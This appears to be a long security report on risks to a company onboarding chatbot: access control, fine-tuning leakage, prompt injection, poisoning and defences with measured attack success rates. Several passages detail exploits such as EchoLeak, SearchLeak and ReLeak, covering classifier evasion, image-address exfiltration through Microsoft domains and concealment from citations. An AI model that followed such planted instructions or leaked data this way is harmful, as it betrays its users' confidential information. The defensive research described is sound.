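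Labels don't protect files and emails that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reported on 3 December that Microsoft was planning a control to keep unlabelled files and emails out of the answers of Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, if its software has classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expected to release the control in January 2027.

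### Why an instruction to keep secrets is not an access rule

A builder who has not filtered search results by user permissions may instead use the system prompt to tell the model never to reveal salaries. AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations*, written for customers worried about documents leaking to unauthorised people, explains that prompts and guardrails match patterns and do not authorise anyone. A language model has no built-in way to decide who may see which data, so AWS puts that decision in the application, which passes the user's identity to the search.

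An access rule checks a user's identity against a list and gives the same result every time, whereas an instruction to the model only makes some answers more likely than others. The model also cannot verify who is typing, so a user's claim to work in HR can make it more likely to comply.

An employee can also extract a secret gradually, through questions that each look harmless. Balashov and colleagues simulated such an insider questioning a Copilot-like assistant that could access a confidential document. A system prompt forbade disclosure and a classifier checked for manipulation, but in one case the simulated attacker rebuilt a 500-word report with 90 per cent accuracy over 20 turns. If a secret contains H bits of uncertainty and each answer reveals b bits, the attacker needs about H/b questions. For example, if an employee knows that a colleague earns one of 64 possible round sums, the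 uncertainty is 6 bits (2⁶ = 64), so six truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to find the salary.

These results come from the researchers' own simulations of a hypothetical company, and some look optimistic. They report extracting a secret key of n bits with over 99 per cent success in about n questions. For a 128-bit key, with no question repeated, the model would have to answer each one correctly more than 99.99 per cent of the time. It is more believable that the model leaks secrets than that it leaks them this reliably. In the same work, a second model that checked the answers missed 12 per cent of the unauthorised text. A search filter would have removed the document before the first question.

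Little research covers defences against this slow kind of extraction. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts 56 papers mainly about defences. Of these, 19 concern access control and confidentiality, but only two of the 56 consider what an attacker can accumulate over many questions or records. Studies also report leakage in units that can't be converted into one another, so nobody can rank the defences by how much they leak.

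Direct questioning can extract the system prompt too. Chen and colleagues found that some models repeat retrieved passages on request, and the system prompt reaches the model in the same run of text. A firm should write its system prompt on the assumption that staff will read it, leaving out passwords and any prohibition that reveals a secret. If the example firm told its chatbot never to discuss the closure of the Leeds office, anyone who obtained the prompt would learn that the office was closing.

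### The hire who is an attacker from the first day

Some new employees take the job in order to steal. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI jointly warned employers that North Korean IT workers were using false identities to win remote jobs abroad. In January 2025 the FBI added that some of these workers, once discovered, had held stolen company code and data to ransom.

Such a hire passes every check in the previous section's cases. The login is genuine, the second proof of identity works, and the firm has allowed access to the records the hire opens. The onboarding chatbot will explain where the firm keeps things and whom to ask for access, as it is designed to. The risk of theft therefore depends heavily on what the firm has left open to everyone. Suppose one employee in a thousand is dishonest enough to steal a salary list. The chance that at least one person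 with access is that dishonest is about 1.2 per cent if 12 people can open the list, and about 86 per cent if all 2,000 employees can.

Identity checks before hiring are the main defence against fraudulent hires. Within the chatbot, the firm can give every new employee access to only the onboarding collection at first, and add other documents when a manager confirms that the job needs them. This is somewhat less convenient for honest recruits in their first weeks. It will not stop a fraudulent hire whose job requires sensitive data, such as someone employed to maintain the payroll database.

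### Models trained on internal documents

A firm can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the firm's own documents. The text then influences the model's parameters, and a filter that withholds documents can't remove it. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a firm fine-tunes a model on its files, including HR's pay policies, and then lets an employee who has no right to read those policies use it. The model may reveal them anyway, perhaps in paraphrase and perhaps without the employee trying to find them. The researchers report no new leak rates, relying instead on earlier experiments in which models repeated training text word for word and larger models did so more.

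They find that each of the usual defences works only some of the time. Deleting names and account numbers from the training text leaves the pay policy intact. A filter on the answers cannot detect whether a sentence came from a document that the employee may not read. The most rigorous defence is differential privacy, which trains the model so that it comes out nearly the same whether or not any one record was included. A number called ε limits how much one record can still reveal, and a smaller ε is safer. But information about a pay policy appears in many documents. For k related records the limit loosens from ε to kε, so 200 documents allow up to 200 times the privacy loss, and reducing ε to compensate makes the model perform too poorly to use.

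Bhatt and colleagues instead propose a strict rule that a firm may give a user access to a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training set. The user could then already look up any training data the model reveals. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, has built a version of this rule into Copilot Tuning, which it sells for training models on company data. The argument holds despite this commercial interest, as long as the permissions are right.

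The practical difficulty is choosing the documents. Training on more of them leaves fewer people who may use the result. Suppose that 300 documents in the example firm are open to all 2,000 employees, 900 more to its 150 managers, and a separate 5,000 to the 12 people in HR. The software takes each distinct set of readers, gathers every document that all of them may open, adds anyone else who may open that whole collection, and multiplies the people by the documents:

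| Model for | People | Documents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2,000 | 300 | 600,000 |
| Managers | 150 | 1,200 | 180,000 |
| HR | 12 | 5,300 | 63,600 |

The method selects the option with the largest product, so the firm gets a model for all staff. If the administrator requires at least 1,000 training documents, the firm gets the managers' model instead. Nobody has a fast general method for finding the best of all possible combinations, but this shortcut works well when a few sets of readers cover most documents, as they do in many companies.

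New hires have the narrowest access rights in the firm, so they could use only the model trained on the 300 documents, which retrieval can already search. Bhatt and colleagues believe that fine-tuning instils specialist knowledge better than retrieval does, but a chatbot that explains pay dates hardly needs specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the salary list turns out to have been among the 300 documents, the firm would have to withdraw the fine-tuned model and train another, whereas it could delete the list from a retrieval index in minutes.

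### Rules for everyone in the conversation

Most permission checks consider only the person who asks. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the software should check the rights of everyone who will see the answer or who has supplied part of the question. Suppose the new hire and an HR adviser share a chat with the example firm's assistant, and the adviser asks about pay bands. The adviser may open all eight passages in the earlier table. If the assistant checks only the adviser's rights, it posts the salary list where the new hire can read it. Under the proposed rule, it may use only the passages both people may open, which are the same five as before.

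The rule matters most in email, where the other person may be hostile. In the researchers' main example, Bob sends Alice a friendly note proposing a meeting, with an instruction in it that she cannot see. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant follows the hidden instruction, looks up the revenue of a confidential project, finds that it is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends it, which gives Bob the figure. No filter on the answer would flag a date, and Alice's own review does not catch the leak.

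Ordinary permissions, even accurate ones, do not help here, because Alice is entitled to every file that the assistant opened for her, and the planted text exploited that access. Under the participant rule, the assistant would also check whether Bob may see the revenue figure. Since he may not, it would leave the figure out or ask for Alice's consent first.

This stops the attack as described, but when Bob works outside the company, the assistant can use almost nothing except what Bob already has, so Alice loses much of the help she wanted with her reply. If the assistant asks for her consent each time, she may start granting it without reading the requests. The researchers do not measure either effect. They also acknowledge that permissions change and that permission lists can be wrong, as with the salary list that everyone could open.

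The rule also requires the software to work out who will receive the data, which is easy in a reply to Bob. It was harder in EchoLeak, where Copilot sent the victim's data to an outside server. A check on the people in the conversation would have found only the victim, unless it also counted the sender of an email that the search happened to retrieve.

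## The view that planted instructions cannot be reliably stopped

In EchoLeak, as in Bob's email to Alice, correct permissions did not help, because the assistant followed the attacker's instructions using the victim's permissions. Some specialists conclude that training and filtering cannot guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions an outsider has planted. They expect any assistant that reads outside text to carry this risk for as long as it is in use, and they want firms to plan for a successful attack.

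### Why a model cannot wall off instructions from data

A language model computes P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. Suppose the example firm's system prompt takes up tokens 1 to 400, the retrieved passages 401 to 2,000 and the new hire's question 2,001 to 2,012. The model receives these as a single sequence of 2,012 tokens, and the formula has no term for who wrote which part. The builder can put markers around the passages, but the markers are tokens too. They work only because the model was trained on similar markers, and they make some answers less likely without ruling any out.

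A database, by contrast, can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send values separately from the command. The database settles the command's structure before any value arrives, so if someone types a command where an employee's name should go, it looks for an employee with that name and finds none. This holds for every possible input, including tricks that nobody has invented yet. A language model never fixes the meaning of the operator's instructions before the passages arrive, because it works out every token of its answer from the whole sequence.

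Telling the model to disregard anything in a document that looks like an instruction does not solve the problem either, because a staff handbook consists largely of instructions, such as when to submit a form and whom to call about a lost badge. The chatbot has to pass these on to the new hire without carrying them out. To do this reliably, it would have to identify who wrote each sentence and whom it addresses, and an attacker can lie about both in the same plain text.

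### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, sets out the agency's case that some risk will always remain. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy by making the privileged program check on whose behalf it is acting. The payroll lookup described earlier does this by using the person's login, not the number in the request, to choose the record. A model cannot make an equivalent check on the text it receives, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that firms can reduce how often someone confuses it and how much damage follows, but cannot remove the flaw.

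He concludes that a firm should assume an attacker who gets text to the model can use every tool the model can, and should ask what the worst result would be. In the example firm, the attacker could open help desk tickets. With an agent like Workday's, which can update payment elections, the attacker might be able to redirect someone's salary. If the firm cannot tolerate that result, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model at all. Otherwise he prefers limits that ordinary software enforces, though these also have drawbacks.

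He is sceptical of products that promise to stop prompt injection. Filters that block known attack phrases fail because attackers can reword a request endlessly. Training a model to give instructions priority and labelling outside text as data can both make attacks harder, but he describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He does see one advantage for defenders, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, and a log of failed tool calls may reveal the attempt early.

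A small remaining risk matters because an attacker can try many times. Suppose a planted email succeeds one time in a hundred, and an attacker sends the firm 300 differently worded emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because a defence that recognises one email may recognise similar ones. A correctly written parameterised query would stop all 300 attempts if they were SQL injections.

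The NCSC's pessimism is more credible than a security vendor's because it has no product to sell. But David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, and he reasons from how current models work. He doesn't prove that a future design could not keep instructions and data apart, or estimate how often attacks succeed. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them protected, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. He fears that firms are now building language models into their applications in the same way.

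### EchoLeak, safeguard by safeguard

EchoLeak got past all of the several layers of defence Microsoft had given Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research team that found the vulnerability. Only a company's own staff can question Copilot, but it searches their mailboxes, and anyone can email them.

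The email first had to reach the model. If retrieval picks passages close in meaning to the question, an email about one subject will come up only for questions about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to an office matter. The first was employee onboarding, followed by common HR questions and leave of absence. A new hire who asked Copilot an ordinary question about her first week could have brought the email into its input without ever opening it.

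Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions, to keep them from reaching the model. It relied on the assumption that an attack looks like a command to an AI. The researchers worded their attack as a request to the email's recipient and never mentioned an assistant. Ravia adds that developers lack good examples to train such a classifier on, because an attack can take any subject, tone or language. Since office email is full of genuine requests to the recipient, a classifier strict enough to catch this attack would probably have blocked a lot of legitimate email.

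The planted text led Copilot to put sensitive details into a web address. Web servers usually record each address a visitor requests, so whoever runs the server can read any details it contains. Microsoft had foreseen this and removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. However, the filter recognised only the more common of the two link notations in Markdown, the simple formatting language that Copilot uses.

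A link sends data out only when the user clicks it, so the researchers had Copilot include an image instead. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request includes the image's address, which contains the data. The assumption that nothing leaves the company until the user does something was therefore wrong. Microsoft's filter for images had the same gap as its filter for links.

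Copilot's page also had a content security policy, which listed the sites from which the browser could load images. Most were Microsoft's own services. The list was safe only if the listed sites did not forward requests elsewhere. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, although the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the stolen data to the attacker.

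Copilot's source references might still have alerted the victim, but the email asked its recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. This is a warning for designs such as NIST's, which rely on readers to check the cited page, because a manipulated model may not cite the page that manipulated it.

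Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Ravia says that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral are more hopeful than the NCSC that planted instructions can be stopped. They argue that a hard separation between outside and internal text could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest tagging outside text and instructing the model to treat it as having no authority. Tagging might well have made the EchoLeak email less effective, but it does not create a hard separation because the model receives the tags as more tokens. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages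 away from Copilot in some situations, which is more reliable but prevents Copilot from helping users with those messages.

### SearchLeak and the dispute over its severity

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opens Copilot's search page with the attacker's question already filled in. Copilot runs the question at once and searches the victim's mailbox on the attacker's behalf.

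In this attack, the planted text appeared where the user's own question belongs, so even a model that always put its user's requests above anything in a document would have followed it. The failure was in the surrounding software, which accepted text from a link as if the user had typed it.

The other two failures resembled EchoLeak's. Microsoft neutralised dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers, but only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays its answer piece by piece, so the browser had already requested the image before the safeguard acted. The allowed-domain list then let the request through to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched the attacker's address from its own servers. In Taler's demonstration the stolen data was an email's subject line, which can contain a login code. He says the same method could reach meeting notes and salary files that Copilot had indexed.

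Sources disagree on how serious this flaw was. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, labels it "Critical" but gives it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference to the click, which Microsoft counted as an action by the victim, while the database's score treats the attack as needing none. The CVSS formula multiplies one part of the score by 0.62 if the victim has to act and by 0.85 if not. All else equal, this raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5.

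Microsoft's score fits the facts better, because Varonis itself describes the victim clicking a link. The need for a click is only limited reassurance, because staff learn to check where a link leads and this one led to Microsoft. Neither score reflects how much a particular victim has access to, which matters more to the firm. A click by someone in HR would expose far more than a click by a recruit in her first week. Microsoft marked the flaw as unexploited and already repaired.

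### ReLeak and the search for new exits

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak, in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Each attack began with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request, and Microsoft's injection protections failed each time. Punto Informatico reports that Copilot did not carry out direct commands but could be deceived by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The EchoLeak email got through in the same way.

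The three attacks sent the data out in different ways. In one, Copilot put it into an image address that Bing fetched. In another, Copilot created a file containing a link, and Microsoft's background software later opened the link, even after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft says in its documentation that the isolated environment for such code blocks outgoing traffic.

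| Attack | Way in | What the victim did | How the data left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, fetched by a Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Text inside a link | Clicked the link | Image address, fetched by Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Made a normal request | Program code that contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
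| ReLeak, documents | Email | Made a normal request | Link in a new file, opened by background software | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Made a normal request | Image address, fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft received the ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August, and completed the last repair 109 days after the first report. Customers could not have protected themselves against these specific flaws in that time because they did not know about them. Bing's reappearance in ReLeak is also awkward for Microsoft, which had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in June. The published accounts don't make clear whether the earlier repair was incomplete or the researchers found a separate route through Bing.

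Cato knew of no customers affected by the ReLeak attacks. Microsoft is well placed to look for victims of most of these attacks, since the data passed through its servers, but it also has the most to lose from finding one. The researchers work for firms that sell protection against such attacks. The lack of known victims is good evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence against a careful theft from a single company, because the victim would have had little to notice.

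This evidence partly supports the view that ordinary software flaws are the main danger. Taler himself says that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, and two of them were old kinds of web flaw. If Microsoft had closed every route for data to leave, the planted text could not have sent anything out. But Copilot keeps gaining such routes. In the ReLeak attacks, its abilities to create files and run code both became ways to send data out. Microsoft has closed these routes one at a time, after researchers found them, while the attackers' way in has hardly changed since EchoLeak. This pattern is the best practical evidence for the NCSC's position, although five attacks on a single product cannot show how other assistants would fare.

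### What an in-house chatbot would need to be exposed

All of these attacks concern an assistant that firms buy. Professional researchers told Microsoft about the flaws, and Microsoft fixed them for everyone at once. Nobody is likely to do the same for a chatbot that a firm of 2,000 people wrote for itself. Such a chatbot is a less attractive target than Copilot, but its flaws may last longer. Ravia says any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted text could be open to similar attacks. His company sells a defence against them, so a firm needs a way to check his claim for itself.

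In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison expects this kind of theft wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Ravia had proposed a new term, "LLM scope violation", for an outside email that makes a model use data from beyond the email itself. Willison says the pattern is not new, because models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. His version is more useful to a firm checking its own chatbot, because the firm can inspect each condition separately.

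The example firm's chatbot has access to little private data as long as the HR folder contains only forms. The misplaced salary list would change that. Conversations might too, because anything in the model's input can be stolen, including earlier messages in the same chat. If a recruit types in her bank account number and retrieval later brings a planted passage into the chat, the passage could be used to steal the number.

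Outside text is harder to keep out of the chatbot's knowledge base than it seems. The firm wrote its handbook, but the pension provider may have written the pension leaflet, and a software maker may have written half the IT guides. New features can also let outsiders add text without the firm intending it. For example, the firm might let the chatbot search old help desk tickets to learn how colleagues solved similar problems. If the help desk opens a ticket for every email it receives, anyone with an email address can then add text to the knowledge base.

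How planted instructions could get data out of the firm depends mostly on the chat page. If the page loads images from any address, it has the same route out that EchoLeak used. If it shows clickable links to any address, an attacker needs one click from the user. Tools can also send data out. The chatbot's tickets stay inside the firm today, but if an outside contractor took over the help desk, any text the model put in a ticket would go to the contractor's system. A firm with one chat page and one tool can list these routes in an afternoon, which Microsoft cannot easily do for Copilot.

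The example firm currently meets Willison's conditions only partly, and an attack like EchoLeak could steal little from it. Moving the salary list, searching only reviewed documents or blocking outside images would each break the combination. This is an inference from how the attacks worked, because nobody in these cases tested an in-house onboarding bot. Willison's conditions also cover only theft. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2024) lists a way in, control of the instructions and then either a way out or a way to cause an impact. An onboarding chatbot can cause an impact by giving a wrong answer that someone acts on.

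### Poisoning the knowledge base

Poisoning a knowledge base means adding or altering documents so that retrieval selects them and the chatbot's answers change. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes PoisonedRAG, an attack on questions that the attacker knows in advance. Each poisoned passage must both match the question closely enough for retrieval to select it and lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer.

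Onboarding suits this kind of attack because its questions are predictable. Every new hire asks how to get paid, whereas hardly anyone could guess what a company's lawyers will ask an assistant next week. A small collection may also contain only two or three legitimate pages on the subject, which makes a planted page more likely to be among the passages the model receives.

Later attacks depend less on guessing what users will ask. GASLITE creates text that ranks highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept, and UniC-RAG uses a small set of texts to cover many different questions. EchoLeak's long email was a simpler, practical version of the same idea. Some attacks work only when a question contains a certain signal, so a tester who asks ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. Others make the chatbot refuse legitimate questions, which in an onboarding bot would look like a fault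 and send recruits back to the help desk. Attackers can also poison the memory that some assistants keep between sessions, and so affect later actions.

In 42 of the survey's 64 papers on attacks, the main attack poisons documents before retrieval. Only four of its 56 papers on defences focus mainly on that stage, by checking where documents come from and whether someone has altered them. The survey drew its final set from 552 eligible papers, so the exact ratio depends partly on which were chosen, and it reflects research activity rather than how often criminals use these attacks. Even so, the wide gap suggests that a firm will find few tested products to protect its documents.

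Many defences later in the process assume that poisoned text looks unusual or stands apart from the other passages. Newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection, so these filters have little to detect when a planted page reads like the rest of the handbook.

### A false payroll form

Suppose a thief emails the example firm's HR department, posing as the firm's payroll supplier, and attaches an updated set-up guide for new staff. A busy staff member saves the guide in the HR folder. The guide contains no hidden text and never mentions an AI. It is well written and accurate, except that it directs new employees to a payroll form on a site the thief controls and claims that this form has replaced the old one.

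The chatbot's software indexes the folder overnight. The next morning a new hire asks how to set up her payroll account, and the software retrieves both the false guide and the genuine IT guide. The guides give different addresses, and only the false one explains why, so the model gives her the thief's address.

The firm's safeguards all work as intended. The access rules let her see the guide because HR meant it for all staff. An injection classifier finds no command to an AI. The system prompt forbids the chatbot to collect bank details and requires it to send people to the official system, and it appears to comply. If the firm has adopted NIST's final check, the answer passes because a retrieved passage supports it. The source reference points to a real document in the HR folder. Blocking outside images makes no difference because no company data leaves through the chatbot.

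She enters her payroll login and bank details on the fake form, and the thief uses the login to redirect her salary. If the firm takes on six people a week and nobody notices until the first payday four weeks later, 24 recruits may have received the same answer.

In this case, even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still give the wrong address, because the false guide is data and the chatbot is supposed to rely on it. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a stranger's text from becoming a command, but it will still return a false record that somebody has saved in the database.

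The firm could have prevented the loss without detecting any manipulation. Before accepting the new guide, HR could have rung the supplier on a number it already had. The chat page could have refused to display links outside a short list of company addresses, which is practical because an onboarding bot needs so few. The list should exclude any service that forwards visitors to other sites; Microsoft's list included such a service. If the payroll system had required a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, a copied password would not have been enough to log in, although a thief who relayed the code quickly might still have got in. Once the fraud came to light, the firm could search the chatbot's log for the false address and warn everyone who had received it.

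## The view that training and filtering can make attacks rare enough

Companies that build language models, and the suppliers that sell filters for them, mostly accept that some planted instructions will get through, but they think the risk is manageable. Email providers have never stopped all spam, nor banks all card fraud, but both have cut losses to a level businesses tolerate, and they expect the same of prompt injection. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that "no model is completely immune" and that its goal is to make attacks much harder and costlier. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

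Supporters of this view argue that the example firm can keep an assistant that searches email and outside documents as long as it is harder to fool than the people it helps. A criminal who wants the firm's payroll money can already ring HR and pretend to be an employee, and eventually somebody will believe him. If fooling the chatbot takes hundreds of attempts and fooling a clerk takes three phone calls, he will use the phone. Most of these supporters sell the models or the filters, so their figures need checking.

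### How each layer works

Developers start by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks each kind of text and gives priority to the higher-ranked text when two pieces conflict. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages and finally anything that a search or tool returns. The model should then answer the new hire's question about printers and ignore the hidden line in the printer guide that promotes the canteen's soup.

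*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 model to resist such attacks. A second model, also called GPT-Red, acts as the attacker. In each round it edits one thing the defending model will receive, such as a search result or the body of an email, gets the defender's response, and revises the text. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. The researchers then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. One hard kind of attack imitates the model's own working notes, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.

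A firm that rents a model cannot retrain it, but it can mark the retrieved text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to do this at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The software can put a symbol before and after each passage, put one between all its words, or encode the passage in a form that a capable model can decode. The system prompt tells the model never to obey marked text.

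Hines and colleagues planted simple instructions in 1,000 documents and asked models to summarise them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about half the attacks succeeded, and a warning in the system prompt barely helped. Putting a symbol between the words of each document cut the rate to 3.1 per cent. Encoding the documents cut it to zero but made that model much worse at ordinary tasks. The models are old, and the attacks were all similar. Hines and colleagues also warn that an attacker who learns which symbols mark the start and end of a passage could insert the same symbols.

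Google tried a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, which made the model less likely to act on it. The researchers expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right about how it worked, spotlighting does less to help the model tell where text came from than its inventors hoped.

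Classifiers can score text before the main model receives it or check the answer afterwards. Google says that when Gemini finds something suspicious in a user's email or files, it may warn the user, leave out the malicious part or use none of the content. But attacks are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the example firm's chatbot retrieves 100,000 passages a year, ten of them planted, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of planted passages while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. It will flag nine attacks and about 1,000 ordinary passages, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, and staff will soon ask the firm to make it less strict.

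Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that the other layers miss. Software or staff search the logs for signs of an attack, then remove the planted document and update the filters to recognise the new trick. Google describes a continuous programme that catalogues new attacks found by its own testers and by outsiders, so that it can prepare defences before criminals use those attacks. The example firm could more simply have software alert the help desk whenever an answer contains a web address that has not appeared in an earlier answer.

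Suppose that 5 per cent of planted texts fool the model and that the classifier misses 10 per cent of all planted texts. If these failures are independent, 0.5 per cent of the texts get past both. If the texts that fool the model are also the ones that the classifier misses, as with the email in EchoLeak, the rate stays close to 5 per cent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore argues that firms should combine detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, including some that the attacker cannot easily change, such as a document's source.

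### Success rates published in 2026

The success rate of an attack is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6 without its usual filters, and report a success rate below 4 per cent, averaged over attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the developer's tests of its model, gives two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. A single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 20.0 per cent of the time. All these figures could be accurate, and a salesperson could choose which to quote.

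The Opus 5 card uses a test by Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, those for Opus 4.8. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the figures for Gemini 4 Argon.

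| Model and setting | Who measured | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | Anthropic | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with added safeguards) |
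| Claude Opus 5, general test | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | Gray Swan | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6, contest scenarios | OpenAI | Average per attempt | Below 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tool use, no outside filters | Google DeepMind | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tool use, no outside filters | Google DeepMind | Up to 320 | 34% |

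The rows come from different tests, so they do not rank the models, but they do show that the same model can be safe in one job and easy to fool in another. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts while writing code, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports few failures when attacks came through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. An outsider will reach an onboarding chatbot through its documents, so a low failure rate for typed attacks is a poor measure of the danger from a planted page.

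*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest that no single developer controlled. Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A successful attack had to trigger a specified action and, usually, leave no trace in the answer that the user would see. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

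The test closest to an in-house chatbot comes from *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave an assistant a company knowledge base and a web tool, then asked it to summarise a blog page that contained hidden instructions to find a project secret and send it out. With the same collection of disguised instructions, the attack succeeded in 72.4 per cent of cases on Grok 4 and never on GPT-5 Nano. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, and 0.3 per cent of the time on a Gemini model with 8 billion. The researchers tried each disguise once and added no filters. A firm can therefore cut its risk a great deal through its choice of model, before it buys any further defence.

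### What happened when attackers adapted

Most tests replay a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can look at what failed and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adjusted to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The attacks came from four sources. A program used the target model's internal calculations to choose better words for an attack. A second model learned to write attacks by trial and reward. In a search method, a model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

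They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Seven of these can be added to an existing model, and these are their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model and the search method as the adaptive attack:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Typical queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
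| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
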